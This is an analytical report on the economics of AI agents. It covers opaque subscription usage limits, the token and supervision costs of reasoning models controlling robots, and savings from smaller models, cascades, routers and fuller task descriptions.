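Anthropic shows subscribers their usage as a percentage of an amount it doesn't disclose. The model, effort level, tools and length of the conversation affect how fast they use it up, and Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* adds that reused content from the cache counts less. OpenAI states its limits as a range of messages, but the top of the range for GPT-6 Astra on Plus is nine times the bottom. Morph cites a complaint from a Plus user who used up the five-hour allowance in two turns. Another user reported that the last 21% of a weekly allowance disappeared while the agent was idle.

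Part of the uncertainty is unavoidable. A fixed number of tokens would be misleading because an output token can cost 50 or 100 times as much as a cached one. A fixed number of messages would be worse, because the fifty-turn and hundred-turn sessions could each start from a single message, but the longer one would use 2.8 times as much of an allowance that followed GPT-6 Astra's prices. OpenAI's credits do account for these differences, so a company that keeps its weekly allowance private is choosing not to state it in a unit like credits.

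This choice lets the provider reduce the allowance without changing a published number if demand rises faster than computing capacity. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust limits at its discretion, and its *What is the Max plan?* adds that the company doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service. Subscribers therefore pay a fixed fee for an amount of work that can change. Google's users objected to this in *Why is “No weekly rate limit” no longer true?*, after the company changed that phrase in its plan description to "Highest weekly rate limits".

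Subscribers can check for some quota changes themselves. If a harness records token counts, they can calculate a session's cost at list prices and divide it by the share of the quota the session used. A $17 session that uses 5% of the weekly quota implies a weekly allowance of about $340. If a similar session with the same model later uses 10%, either the allowance has halved or the provider now weights some tokens more heavily. Subscribers who see only the percentage can't tell whether one of these changes occurred or the agent did more work.

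## What it costs to run a robot with a reasoning model

A reasoning model can control either a command line or a robot, and the provider bills each turn the same way. The usual alternative for robots is a robot policy, a model trained on robot data that turns camera images directly into movements and generally runs on local hardware. Most of the spending on a robot policy comes before the robot does any work. A general-purpose model needs only a harness to start, but the customer pays for every decision it makes.

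### Paying for training or paying for decisions

A robot policy learns a task from recordings of somebody teleoperating the robot through it hundreds of times, according to a roboticist interviewed in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*. Each recording takes up a person and a robot. Running the finished policy is cheap by comparison. Three policies on an NVIDIA leaderboard need between 27 and about 70 gigabytes of GPU memory. At the $2 an hour Erdil assumed for renting a GPU, a minute of operation costs about 3 cents.

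*Self-Improving Embodied Agents*, a survey by Dong, Xia and colleagues (2026), describes how general-purpose models moved into robot control. Language models first chose among pretrained skills, then wrote programs that computed the movements, and in 2026 began to issue low-level commands themselves. The survey notes that published tests do not show whether these models were trained on robot data. If they were, customers already pay for some robot training through the price of tokens.

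Suppose a policy costs $F$ to train for a task and $v$ per attempt to run, while a general-purpose model costs $c$ per attempt. If both succeed equally often, the policy becomes cheaper after

$$n = \frac{F}{c - v}$$

attempts. With invented values of $5,000 for training, 5 cents per attempt for the policy and $2 for the general-purpose model, that takes about 2,600 attempts. A factory that repeats one movement all day gets there within weeks, but a household that wants a different chore every hour may never do so.

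Calling a large model for every small movement of a robot would be very expensive. In *CAPEX*, Aarya, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-6 Astra operate simulated kitchen robots whose controllers adjusted the arm 20 times a second. In their simplest setup, the model chose only the next position of the hand, and each request cost just under 4 cents. A request at every control step would cost about 75 cents per second of motion, even if the model could answer that fast.

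Running reasoning models on real robots has cost amounts of the same order as running them on simulated ones. In *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026), a test published by the data company Toloka, GPT-6 Astra controlled a two-armed robot for about $5 per episode (one attempt at a task). It succeeded 90% of the time on the harder of two object-selection tests, compared with 30% for conventional control software.

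### Why the context costs more than the thinking

*Fewer Tokens, Better Action* (Si, Bi and colleagues, 2026) includes a turn-by-turn record of GPT-6 Astra moving a bowl from a stove to a plate in simulation. The model called one tool at a time, and the harness returned three camera images after every movement. The session took 20 turns and used 1.04 million input tokens. The context grew from 20,000 tokens on the first turn to about 75,000 near the end.

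If every turn had read only the original 20,000 tokens, the total would have been 400,000. The other 640,000 came from rereading what the session had added, mostly camera images and measurements. A turn that returned three images added about 3,300 tokens to the context, while one that returned only measured positions added about 1,200. The customer was still paying for the model to reread old images showing where the bowl had been.

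On the tasks that both agents in the study solved, output, including reasoning, made up at most 17% of either agent's bill on any benchmark.

The token counts in *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) lead to a similar split. HexaShell is a harness in which GPT-6 Astra writes a short program at each turn. The figures below are averages over 34 tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, with and without a page of written guidance on each task. The dollar amounts use GPT-6 Astra's list prices and assume that all uncached input counts as a cache write.

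| Part of the bill | Tokens without guidance | Cost | Tokens with guidance | Cost |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Cached input | 670,000 | $0.67 | 607,000 | $0.61 |
| New input | 167,000 | $2.09 | 75,000 | $0.94 |
| Reasoning | 7,300 | $0.37 | 4,100 | $0.21 |
| Other output | 4,100 | $0.20 | 3,700 | $0.19 |
| Total | | $3.33 | | $1.94 |

Input accounts for at least 80% of the cost in both cases, and reasoning for about 11%. With guidance, a turn used about 150 reasoning tokens and 25,000 tokens of context. A reasoning token costs 50 times as much as a cached one, so 150 reasoning tokens cost as much as 7,500 cached tokens. Even if all the context came from the cache, it would cost about three times as much as the reasoning.

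New input is the largest item, probably in part because HexaShell discards old pictures. When a session has more than 20 pictures, the harness replaces the oldest with placeholders until 14 remain. This shortens the context but breaks the cache match for everything after the first placeholder. HexaShell removes several pictures at once so that the cache match breaks less often.

Discarding pictures doesn't seem to hurt. Gao and colleagues reran 1,140 episodes with room for 90 pictures instead of 20, and successes rose only from 805 to 818, a difference well within chance. Robot tests are also noisy. In each of those comparisons, 15% to 19% of episodes changed outcome between runs, even when the change to the harness made no measurable difference.

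Withholding new pictures is riskier. When Si and colleagues gave the tool-calling agent images only on request, its success rate on one benchmark fell from 83.0% to 68.5%. On the tasks that all versions solved, the agent still used about as many input tokens as before because it took more turns.

Raising the reasoning effort can be good value, because reasoning is such a small part of the bill. Gao and colleagues compared high effort with xhigh, the level below max, on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks. Xhigh used 3.7 times as many reasoning tokens per episode (2,711 against 740), but the episodes took only 6% longer. The extra reasoning costs about 10 cents per episode at list prices. Successes rose from 1,229 to 1,284 out of 1,500, so each additional success cost about $2.70, if the rest of the session's token use stayed the same.

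### The robot waits, and so does its supervisor

A RoboDojo episode with guidance took HexaShell an average of 591 seconds, or almost ten minutes. Each episode used 469 simulator steps of 0.04 seconds, which is 19 seconds of motion. The model took about 16 seconds to answer each request, so 27 requests took about seven minutes. On a real robot moving at the same speed, the requests and motion together would take about seven and a half minutes, and the arms would stand still for over 95% of that time.

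Extra reasoning accounts for little of the time each request takes. With guidance, requests took 16.1 seconds at high effort and 15.6 seconds at xhigh, although xhigh used 2.4 times as many reasoning tokens per request. Network delays, queues at the provider and reading the context probably take up most of the time. Without guidance, requests took twice as long at xhigh as at high, but the connection to the model was also slower during part of that run, so the cause isn't clear.

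Waiting costs money because it occupies the robot, and often a person as well. If an episode costs $c$ in tokens and lasts $t$ hours, and the robot and its supervisor together cost $w$ per hour, the cost per success becomes

$$\frac{c + w\,t}{p}$$

where $p$ is the success rate. The table compares the token cost with the time taken, failed attempts included. For a supervisor paid $60 an hour, each minute costs a dollar, so the last column can also be read as dollars of supervision.

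| GPT-6 Astra setup | Success rate | Token cost per success | Minutes per success |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Aarya and colleagues, simulated kitchens, one position per request | 12.5% | $9.15 | 39.7 |
| Aarya and colleagues, simulated kitchens, CAPEX | 53.6% | $1.83 | 6.6 |
| Aarya and colleagues, real arms, one position per request | 45% | $1.64 | 4.8 |
| Aarya and colleagues, real arms, CAPEX | 95% | $0.65 | 1.9 |
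| Si and colleagues, RoboDojo | 51% | $4.80 | 25 |
| Gao and colleagues, RoboDojo with guidance | 85% | $2.29 | 11.6 |

CAPEX, described below, lets the model plan several movements per request. In every row, a full-time supervisor would cost roughly three to five times as much as the tokens, before counting the cost of the robot. The simulated times are a rough guide to real ones, since a simulator can run faster or slower than the world, but they suggest that waiting time is a bigger problem for the customer than the token price.

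If one person supervised three to five robots, supervision would cost about as much as the tokens. A second model can also do some of the watching. In Gao and colleagues' experiments on real robots, GPT-6.1-Terra wrote the programs while GPT-6 Astra checked fresh camera images and judged the result, and the pair completed 76 of 90 episodes. One failure may have been a false alarm, because GPT-6 Astra ended the attempt before any movement when somebody appeared in a wrist camera's image. A person still had to reset the scene by hand for some tasks. People also reset scenes in Aarya and colleagues' experiments, and judged whether attempts on the real robots had succeeded.

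### Writing short programs instead of calling one tool at a time

If the number of turns determines both the waiting time and how often the model rereads its history, getting more done in each turn should reduce both. Si and colleagues tested this with a harness called PyRUA-Lean.

An agent that calls tools one at a time usually needs a new turn for each action that depends on the previous result. For example, it moves the arm, reads its position, and then requests a grasp. In PyRUA-Lean, the model writes a short Python program that contains the whole sequence. The program moves the arm above the bowl, attempts the grasp only if the arm arrived, checks the gripper, tries again if necessary, and requests a picture only if the task remains unfinished. The measurements stay in the program's memory, and only the text it prints and the images it requests enter the model's context.

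The agent that wrote programs used 8 turns and 220,000 input tokens on the bowl task, compared with 20 turns and 1.04 million input tokens for the agent that called tools. The program-writing agent asked for 5 images in total, while the tool-calling agent received 33.

For the full comparison, Si and colleagues set up 140 simulated tasks from three benchmarks in five starting arrangements each. GPT-6 Astra attempted each arrangement once with each interface, at high effort, which made 700 pairs of episodes. Both agents had the same turn limit and the same movement and perception functions, including robot policies they could call for a grasp.

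The program-writing agent solved 71.7% of the 700 tasks, while the tool-calling agent solved 63.1%. On the tasks both solved, writing programs reduced the average number of turns from 17.0 to 8.7 and the cost from $1.63 to $0.74. Input tokens fell by 65% but cost fell by only 55%, partly because much of the history the programs eliminated would have been read from the cache at a tenth of the usual price.

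Costs on jointly solved tasks exclude failures. The last column of the next table accounts for them by combining the success rates with the cost ratios that Si and colleagues report for all episodes.

| Tasks | Success: tools | Success: programs | Cost when both solved: tools | Cost when both solved: programs | Saving per success, failures included |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| LIBERO-PRO, one arm at a table | 83.0% | 94.0% | $2.49 | $0.79 | about 65% |
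| RoboTwin 2.0, two arms | 60.0% | 69.2% | $1.00 | $0.66 | about 46% |
| RoboCasa365, simple kitchen tasks | 78.9% | 86.7% | $0.62 | $0.54 | about 7% |
| RoboCasa365, multi-step kitchen tasks | 34.4% | 39.4% | $2.01 | $1.25 | about 38% |

Programs save almost no money on the simple kitchen tasks. The average attempt cost $0.96 with programs and $0.94 with tools, and programs were slightly cheaper per success only because they succeeded more often. A single call to a robot policy often completes most of a simple task, so there are few turns to remove. PyRUA-Lean also starts with a longer description of its functions, and failed attempts ran close to the 40-turn limit with either interface.

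PyRUA-Lean's higher success rate is partly due to the test's limit on turns, which favours an agent that does more in each turn. Of the 700 cases, 96 were solved only by PyRUA-Lean and 36 only by tool calling. In 52 of those 96, the tool-calling agent ran out of turns. With a higher limit it might have solved some of these, though at an even greater cost. In the other 44 it stopped on its own. Si and colleagues read the records of all 44 and found that in about a quarter, PyRUA-Lean had simply called the same robot policy and been luckier.

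These tests all ran in simulation with a single model, so nobody knows yet how large the saving is on physical robots. The mechanism is clear enough that some of the saving should carry over. But a real gripper misses more often than a simulated one, and a program can recover only from the mistakes its author anticipated.

### Smaller models

Running a small model on local hardware avoids the provider's token prices, but it can still be expensive if the model rarely succeeds. Aarya and colleagues gave the same kitchen tasks to GPT-6 Astra and Qwen3.8-27B, a 27-billion-parameter model that they ran on their own machines. With CAPEX, Qwen succeeded in 5 of 350 attempts and needed 2,332 minutes, or 39 hours, per success. Even if it needed only one GPU at $2 an hour, each success would cost $78 in rent, over 40 times the $1.83 in tokens for Astra. These figures exclude the cost of the robot.

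Training can make a small model much more useful. Si and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, which has 4 billion parameters, on 45 of the LIBERO-PRO arrangements. The model attempted each one repeatedly, and a reinforcement learning algorithm made what it had written in successful episodes more likely. The only reward was for completing the task. On 655 arrangements it had never practised, its success rate rose from 18.8% to 44.1%. A model from the same family with 27 billion parameters reached 29.2% without this training.

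Training took about twelve hours on eight GPUs. At $2 per GPU-hour, that is $192, or about the cost of 80 RoboDojo episodes with GPT-6 Astra. The simulators and robot policies ran alongside training and would add to this cost.

The small model mostly learned to use the interface properly. Before training, it wrote about nine programs at once without seeing the result of the first, and requested 19 images per episode. After training, it wrote one program at a time, read the result before continuing, and requested fewer than one image per episode. The underlying robot policies still performed the grasps, so the model could improve this much without getting better at judging distances.

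How close it came to GPT-6 Astra depends on the task:

| Tasks | Trained 4B model | GPT-6 Astra |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
| RoboCasa365, simple kitchen tasks | 76.7% | 86.7% |
| RoboTwin 2.0 | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| RoboCasa365, multi-step kitchen tasks | 19.4% | 39.4% |
| LIBERO-PRO, tasks not practised | 37.4% | 92.3% |

The two models ran with different loops and time limits, so small differences between their results mean little. The trained model looks like a reasonable first choice for the simple kitchen tasks, but it fails more than half the time on unfamiliar LIBERO-PRO tasks. Almost 17% of its episodes on new tasks reached the 90-minute limit without succeeding. Those episodes alone add about 34 minutes of wasted robot time per success. At $60 an hour for supervision, that is about $34, far more than Astra's tokens would have cost.

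Trying a small model first and calling a large one only after a failure is also harder with a robot than with software. A coding harness can restore the files and start again, but if the small model makes the robot knock a bowl off the table, someone has to pick it up before the large model can try.

### Reusing what worked

A general-purpose model that has set the table a hundred times may start from scratch on the next one. Unless the harness carries over information from earlier runs, the customer pays each time for the model to work out the same things again.

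Text is the cheapest thing to carry over from earlier runs. Gao and colleagues had an analysis agent read the records of those runs and draft about a page of guidance per task, which a person then reviewed. The guidance for plugging in a charger, for example, includes the height at which the plug is fully seated and a warning not to let go before it gets there. With this guidance, success on the 34 RoboDojo tasks rose from 65% to 85%, while turns fell by 17% and reasoning tokens fell by 44%. At list prices, the token cost per success fell from about $5.10 to $2.29.

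Some of that drop may come from caching rather than the guidance. In the runs with guidance, 89% of the input came from the cache, compared with 80% in the runs without it. If the share had been 89% in both, guidance would have cut the cost of an attempt by 21% instead of 42%.

Gao and colleagues developed the guidance over five rounds, with about ten episodes per task in each. At $2 to $3 an episode, that cost $100 to $150 per task, plus the analysis and review. The guidance saves $2.80 per success, so it would take roughly 35 to 55 successes to recover the cost of the episodes. Fewer development runs might be enough, but nobody has measured how few.

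An earlier version of HexaShell stored code and did worse. An optimizer agent wrote special tools for each RoboDojo task, with up to 12 hours of development per task, and produced about 78,000 lines of Python. Once frozen, the tools passed only 36% of the episodes the agent had used to develop them. Some of the tools contained object sizes copied from particular scenes.

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test that allows both kinds of memory. A model controls a simulated Unitree G1 humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks. It practises each task five times, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and is then tested on ten new scenes. If a practice run costs as much as a real one, the five practice runs add 50% to the cost of ten real runs, but only 0.5% to the cost of a thousand.

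CAPEX carries over experience in a different form. GPT-6 Astra plans several hand positions and estimates how likely the arm is to reach each one. The harness executes the plan up to the first position after the opening one with an estimated probability below 50%, then requests a new plan. The model's own estimates were too optimistic, averaging 94% when the arm reached only 70% of the positions it tried, so CAPEX corrects them with a simple statistical model (a logistic regression) fitted to earlier attempts at the same task. It also shows the model up to two of its own earlier successes.

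Across 360 starting arrangements in simulated kitchens, CAPEX cut the cost per success by 80%, from $9.15 to $1.83. Most of the saving came from succeeding more than four times as often. Each attempt also cost less, $0.98 instead of $1.14, but if the success rate had stayed at 12.5%, the cost per success would have fallen only to $7.84.

The memory explains only part of the higher success rate. When Aarya and colleagues erased it before every episode, the model succeeded in 162 of 341 attempts, compared with 185 with memory. Once the memory contained a success, it raised the success rate from 54% to 65%. When it contained only failures, the model succeeded in 7 of 67 attempts, compared with 14 without it, though that difference could be chance.

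The most complete form of reuse is to replace the expensive model entirely. Aarya and colleagues recorded the successful CAPEX episodes and trained small robot policies on them, a process called distillation. At the average cost of $1.83 each, 50 recordings cost about $92. Having GPT-6 Astra do the job another 50 times would cost the same, so the customer recovers the cost of the recordings after about 50 further successes with the small policy, plus however many it takes to cover the training. If the robot made the recordings while doing useful work, they cost nothing extra.

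That calculation assumes the small policy works. The best type of policy averaged a 55% success rate on six simulated tasks, which were chosen because GPT-6 Astra succeeded at them at least 15 times out of 20. It closed a fridge in 98% of attempts but moved food from a toaster to a counter in only 19%. The same type of policy averaged 61% when it learned from an equal number of human demonstrations, so the use of GPT-6 Astra's demonstrations isn't the main reason for the shortfall. All the tests took place in the kitchen layout used for training, and a different kitchen might need new recordings.

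On a real arm, policies trained on 20 recordings per task did poorly, whether GPT-6 Astra or people had made the recordings. One type of policy succeeded in 8 of 30 attempts when trained on GPT-6 Astra's recordings and in 6 of 30 when trained on people's. The other type succeeded in 4 and 3, respectively. Running such a policy incurs no token charges, but a robot that fails this often needs a person to supervise it.

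A model may not make recordings more cheaply than a person. Someone paid $60 an hour who produces a good demonstration every 1 minute and 50 seconds also costs $1.83 per recording. GPT-6 Astra has the advantage that it can run overnight in a simulator, but it loses much of that advantage on a physical robot as long as somebody has to stand by and put the objects back.

### What robot policies still do better

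Precision used to be the clearest example of trained policies outperforming a reasoning agent. In October 2026, Si and colleagues' agent led the public RoboDojo leaderboard overall but did poorly on several tasks that trained policies handled well. It never succeeded at pressing buttons a given number of times, while the best policy succeeded in 96% of attempts. It built a tower of blocks and boards in 2% of attempts, compared with 83%, and poured liquid into a cup in 8%, compared with 67%.

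A few weeks later the same model did most of these things in HexaShell. Without guidance, it passed 29 of 30 episodes on the button task, 14 of 30 on the tower task and 17 of 30 on the pouring task. With guidance, it passed at least 29 of 30 on each task. Gao and colleagues ran these tests themselves on public scenes, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable with the official leaderboard. Still, the October failures seem to have come more from the harness and missing knowledge about the task than from any limit of the model.

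Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reports a similar change across several benchmarks. After a year without measurable progress on precision tasks, the leading system's odds of success rose 21-fold in three months, and general-purpose models now hold the top two places in Playground's index. Playground, which sells evaluations, also projects that within a year the best system will complete 90% of the hardest tasks on a real-robot benchmark for about $12 each. This projection assumes that the pace of three exceptional months will continue for a year, so it is better read as a possibility than a forecast.

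Policies still have an advantage on ordinary tasks for which they have plenty of training data. On the simple kitchen tasks in RoboCasa365, the best trained policies succeeded 86.5% of the time and HexaShell without guidance succeeded 65.6% of the time. With guidance, HexaShell reached 91.1%, again in its developers' own test. A customer who already owns a suitable policy therefore has little reason to pay for tokens for simple tasks such as closing a fridge.

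Speed is a harder problem, and it doesn't show up in most of these benchmarks. HexaShell's simulator pauses until the model answers. In one RoboDojo task, the robot has to recognise an object and pick it from a moving conveyor belt. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 30 of 30 episodes without guidance, but the belt stood still during every request. A real belt would keep moving for the roughly 16 seconds the model takes to answer, and the object would be gone. Cheaper tokens or a higher success rate in a paused simulator wouldn't solve this.

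Robot policies can run fast enough to react, so one solution is to let the general-purpose model decide what to do and have a policy carry out the movement. PyRUA-Lean works this way on three of its benchmarks. When Si and colleagues removed the policies, success on the simple kitchen tasks fell from 86.7% to 65.6%, and the average cost of a solved task rose from $0.54 to $1.37. On the multi-step kitchen tasks, success fell by half, to 20.0%, and the cost rose from $1.25 to $3.08. These costs are only roughly comparable because the sets of solved tasks differ. Costs rose because GPT-6 Astra had to work out each grasp itself, which took more turns. The simple tasks took 19 turns instead of 6.

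## Smaller models, routing and fewer turns

Right-sizing means using the cheapest model, lowest effort setting and fewest turns that still complete the task. For example, a coding agent can send routine tasks to a smaller model, and a robot agent can use a trained policy for routine grasps.

A cheaper model lowers the price of each token, lower reasoning effort reduces how much the model writes per turn, and fewer turns reduce how often it reprocesses the history. One choice can offset the savings from another, as when a cheaper model takes more turns. Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, ran 36 open-weight models on SWE-bench Verified. The best model under 40 billion parameters, a Qwen model, solved 61% of the issues. The researchers chose GLM-4.7-Flash for their cost experiments, although it solved about 43%, because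 the Qwen models took so many more turns that they used more GPU time.

### What "a tenth of the cost" refers to

Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model for coding and other agent work, on 1 December 2026. Amazon (2026) tested it on a private set of software tasks from its own businesses, where Ergo passed 65.4% and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 85.3%. Ergo averaged $1.41 and 14.3 minutes per task. According to The Rundown AI's *Amazon’s Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026), Amazon says this is a tenth of the cost of Opus 5.5 and about 3.5 times the speed. Those ratios imply about $14 and 50 minutes per task for Opus.

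The one-tenth figure is therefore a cost per task, and the gap in token prices is smaller. Ergo costs $1 per million tokens of fresh input and $3 per million of output, against $4 and $20 for Opus 5.5. *刚刚，“云计算一哥”首个开源大模型发布！有美版DeepSeek那味儿了* (金, 2026) gives Ergo's price for cached input as $0.03 per million, compared with $0.20 for Opus. At these prices, the hundred-turn session from earlier sections would cost about $0.72 on Ergo and $4.43 on Opus, so Ergo would cost 16% as much. To reach a tenth, Ergo must also have used perhaps 40% fewer tokens per task.

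Ergo doesn't do that on every task. Bien, in *Amazon Ergo 1.0 for Agents*, had each model turn a podcast transcript into titles, links and a summary. Ergo made 22 calls and Opus made 19, and Ergo wrote 23% more output tokens. Ergo cost between $0.21 and $0.35, depending on how many cache writes Amazon billed, while Opus cost $1.04. That makes Ergo three to five times cheaper on this task, rather than ten. Opus returned 32 verified links and Ergo returned 20, but a single run of each model is little evidence about quality.

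The gap in success rate between Ergo and Opus varies even more than the cost. In Amazon's tests on DeepSWE, a public coding benchmark, Ergo scored 74.2% and Opus 71.3%. On Amazon's very long tasks, Ergo passed only 20.5%, compared with 60.1% for Opus.

### Trying the small model first

A customer can combine models in a cascade, where a small model attempts each task first and a large model takes over only when the small one fails. Zhou and colleagues credit the idea to FrugalGPT, a 2023 paper by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that applied it to single questions.

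If the small model costs $c_s$ per attempt and succeeds with probability $p$, the large one costs $c_L$, and a free and perfect check catches every failure, the average cost per task is

$$c_s + (1-p)\,c_L$$

This is less than $c_L$ whenever $p$ is greater than $c_s/c_L$. A small model that costs a tenth as much as the large one therefore saves money if it solves more than a tenth of the tasks. In Amazon's test, Ergo fails about 35% of tasks, so the cascade costs about 0.1 + 0.35 = 0.45 times as much as using Opus alone.

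The cascade also solves at least as many tasks as Opus would alone, because Opus tries every task Ergo misses. It may solve more if the two models fail on different tasks. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives the example of two models that are each right half the time. If their mistakes are independent, a cascade with a perfect checker is right 75% of the time. But if Opus solves every task that Ergo solves, the cascade's success rate stays at Opus's 85.3%.

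The fallback adds $4.88 to the average cost of a task and raises the success rate by 19.9 percentage points, so each additional success costs about $24.50. A customer who values a solved task at less than that is better off running Ergo alone.

The factor of 0.45 holds only if the tasks Ergo fails cost no more than average to run on Opus, but they are probably harder than average. If they cost 50% more than average, the cascade would cost 0.62 times as much as Opus alone.

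Zhou and colleagues' results show the same effect. They simulated a cascade from recorded runs of GLM-4.7-Flash, with 30 billion parameters, and GLM-4.7, with 355 billion. The cascade used 16.4% fewer GPU-hours than GLM-4.7 alone, a much smaller saving than the 55% in the Ergo example. The small model solved fewer than half of the tasks. The published times suggest that it ran on a single GPU, though the paper doesn't state this. If so, its attempts used about 17% of the GPU-hours needed to run the large model on every task, and the fallbacks used another 67%. The tasks that reached the large model would then have taken about a fifth more GPU-hours than its average task.

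The cascade also took 84.5 minutes per task, up from 41.6, so its saving of 0.9 GPU-hours per task ($1.80 at a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour) is only useful if nobody is waiting for the result.

A cascade can also use one model at two effort levels. *Escalate on Failure* (2026) includes a schedule that gives a local model four tries at a programming problem with thinking off, then four with thinking on. In Smékal's coding runs, low effort cost about 21% as much as max effort. If a test suite can check the result for free, starting at low effort and retrying failures at max effort would save money on any kind of task that low effort solves more than about 21% of the time.

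### When the check is wrong

Zhou and colleagues' cascade decided whether to call the large model by running the benchmark's own tests, which also determined the final score. A developer fixing a new bug rarely has such a complete set of tests. A weaker check can accept a bad fix, which ends the cascade too early, or reject a good one, which pays for the large model unnecessarily. If the check catches a share $d$ of the small model's failures and wrongly rejects a share $f$ of its successes, the large model runs on a share

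$$e = (1-p)\,d + p\,f$$

of the tasks. The table applies this to Ergo and Opus, on the cautious assumption that Opus solves everything Ergo solves.

| Approach | Cost per task | Tasks solved | Cost per success |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Opus 5.5 alone | $14.10 | 85.3% | $16.53 |
| Ergo alone | $1.41 | 65.4% | $2.16 |
| Cascade, perfect check | $6.29 | 85.3% | $7.37 |
| Cascade, check misses 20% of failures | $5.31 | 81.3% | $6.53 |
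| Cascade, check also rejects 10% of good fixes | $6.24 | 81.3% | $7.67 |

When the check misses failures, the cascade looks cheaper because Opus runs less often. But 7% of all tasks then end with a wrong fix from Ergo that the customer believes is right. If correcting one of these later costs more than about $14, the weaker check saves no money. False alarms do less harm because they only add to the bill.

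### Does cheap code cost more to review?

Critics of cheap models argue that failed work and extra checking offset the savings. Pike, who runs a software startup, describes both problems in *How To (Not) Spend $10k/wk on Coding Agents* (2026). On a task that is too hard for it, a cheap model may run for a long time and produce confident but wrong changes, which waste the reviewer's time or reach users. TechRadar's *Beware the token trap*, an opinion piece by Pieter Danhieux, warns that choosing models by token price can add security flaws and hidden technical debt. Danhieux gives no measurements, and he heads a company that sells secure-coding training.

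The cost of review is easy to add to the cascade. Suppose a person checks every attempt by either model, at a cost of $h$ each, and never makes a mistake. The cascade is then cheaper than the large model alone if

$$h < \frac{p\,c_L - c_s}{1-p}$$

For Amazon's tasks the limit is $22.60, which pays for about 23 minutes of review at $60 an hour. The objection therefore holds for changes that take half an hour to check, but not for those that take ten minutes.

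On the very long tasks, where Ergo passes only a fifth of them, the limit falls to $1.86 if the costs are the same. Longer tasks cost more, which raises the limit in proportion, but they also take longer to review. Sending them straight to the large model probably makes sense.

Code that passes its tests can still be hard to maintain. In Amazon's own grading of code quality, Ergo scored 32.1 out of 100 and Opus scored 49.6. Nobody has worked out what that difference costs over the life of a program, so this part of the objection is unresolved.

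### Choosing a model before or during the run

A router picks a model for each task instead of always starting with the small one, which avoids small-model attempts that would fail. Zhou and colleagues simulated a perfect router that sent every hard task straight to the large model. It saved 17.9% of the GPU-hours, only 1.5 percentage points more than the cascade, because hard tasks made up less than a tenth of the benchmark and there were few failed attempts to avoid. A router would save more on work with a larger share of hard tasks.

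Real routers also make mistakes, partly because two similar bug reports can describe a typing error and a fault that runs through several modules. *SWE-Router* (Son, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by letting the cheap model begin. After three turns, a small model trained on past runs estimates the agent's chance of success from what it has found so far. If the estimate is too low, an expensive model starts the task from the beginning without seeing the first attempt, because earlier work had found that a strong model tends to repeat a weak one's mistakes.

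Son and colleagues score routers on a scale where 0 means doing no better than choosing at random between a cheap model and an expensive one, and 1 means matching the expensive model's success rate at the cheap model's cost. With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the cheap model and Gemini 3 Pro as the expensive one, their router scored 0.78 on SWE-bench Verified when it read three turns of work and 0.63 when it read only the task description, so those turns evidently add a lot of information about the bug. The calculation uses a fixed cost per task for each model, although hard tasks cost more.

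Stopping the first model's failing runs early saves little when that model is this cheap. In the Ergo cascade, ending every failing Ergo run immediately would save at most 49 cents per task, or 8% of the bill. The large model's failures are more expensive: both models fail on about 15% of tasks, and the Opus runs on those tasks add $2.07 to the average bill, a third of the total. A judge that could detect tasks neither model will solve would therefore save about four times as much as one that detects only Ergo's failures.

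Some routers choose a model for each turn. Kumar discusses AgentRouter, which reportedly saved 72% while keeping 97% of the best model's quality. It ran office-style workflows of 4 to 12 steps, where little history builds up. In a long coding session, a turn on another model starts with an empty cache, so any saving on input depends on how the cheap model's full price compares with the expensive model's cached price.

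Switching from Opus 5.5 to Ergo makes the next turn more expensive when the history is long, because Ergo reads that history as fresh input at $1 per million tokens, while Opus reads it from cache at $0.20. A turn with 100,000 tokens of history, 2,000 new tokens and 500 tokens of output costs 4 cents if the agent stays on Opus and about 10 cents if it switches to Ergo. The agent would have to stay on Ergo for three or four turns before the switch saved money.

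Delegation avoids this problem. The main model keeps the conversation, and a cheap model receives only one item, such as a long test log, and returns a summary, which makes every later turn cheaper. Kumar shows that delegation can save money only if the number of turns remaining exceeds the cheap model's input price divided by the main model's cached price. For Ergo and Opus, this threshold is five turns, or slightly more when the cost of writing the summary is included.

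In Kumar's simulations, delegation raised the cost in half of the settings. Most tool results are too short to be worth summarising, with medians between 118 and 286 tokens. The huge logs people usually cite as examples are about 1% of results.

### Describing the task better

An agent may need fewer turns if the instructions already contain what it would otherwise have to find out. Smékal tested this in the 2,700 Kimi K3 runs by removing parts of the task description. The full description was 563 to 938 tokens long and covered the user's need, examples of correct behaviour, edge cases, requirements and assumptions. The shortest version kept only a title and a user story (a few sentences on what the user wants and why).

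Smékal found that cutting the full specification down to the user story raised spending by 29.7% on average and the number of turns by 16.4%. The solve rate didn't measurably change, so the agent recovered the missing information by working longer. The average increase in spending is uncertain because there were only five tasks, with increases ranging from 13% to 115%, the largest on a bug in the data library xarray. The 90% interval for the average runs from 5% to 59%, and a 95% interval just includes zero.

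Individually removing the requirements, edge cases or assumptions from the specification changed the cost by a few per cent, which was within the noise. Only removing the worked examples of correct behaviour had a clear effect, increasing the number of turns by 7%. The increase was 20% at low effort and 2% at max effort, presumably because the model works out the correct behaviour anyway when it reasons at length.

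At low effort, using a raw log of failing tests as the task description cost the least on four of the five tasks, which suggests that concrete detail matters more than a tidy document. But failed attempts can raise the cost of getting a working fix. On the Astropy bug described earlier, low effort with the raw log succeeded less than half the time.

The savings are small on tasks like these. Even on the most expensive of the five, cutting the cost of a typical run by 30% saves only about 35 cents, or 20 seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour. That doesn't justify spending ten minutes on a specification. The same percentage saving on a $14 session would pay for about four minutes of writing, and a description used for a nightly job could justify much more.

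### Removing work the agent doesn't need

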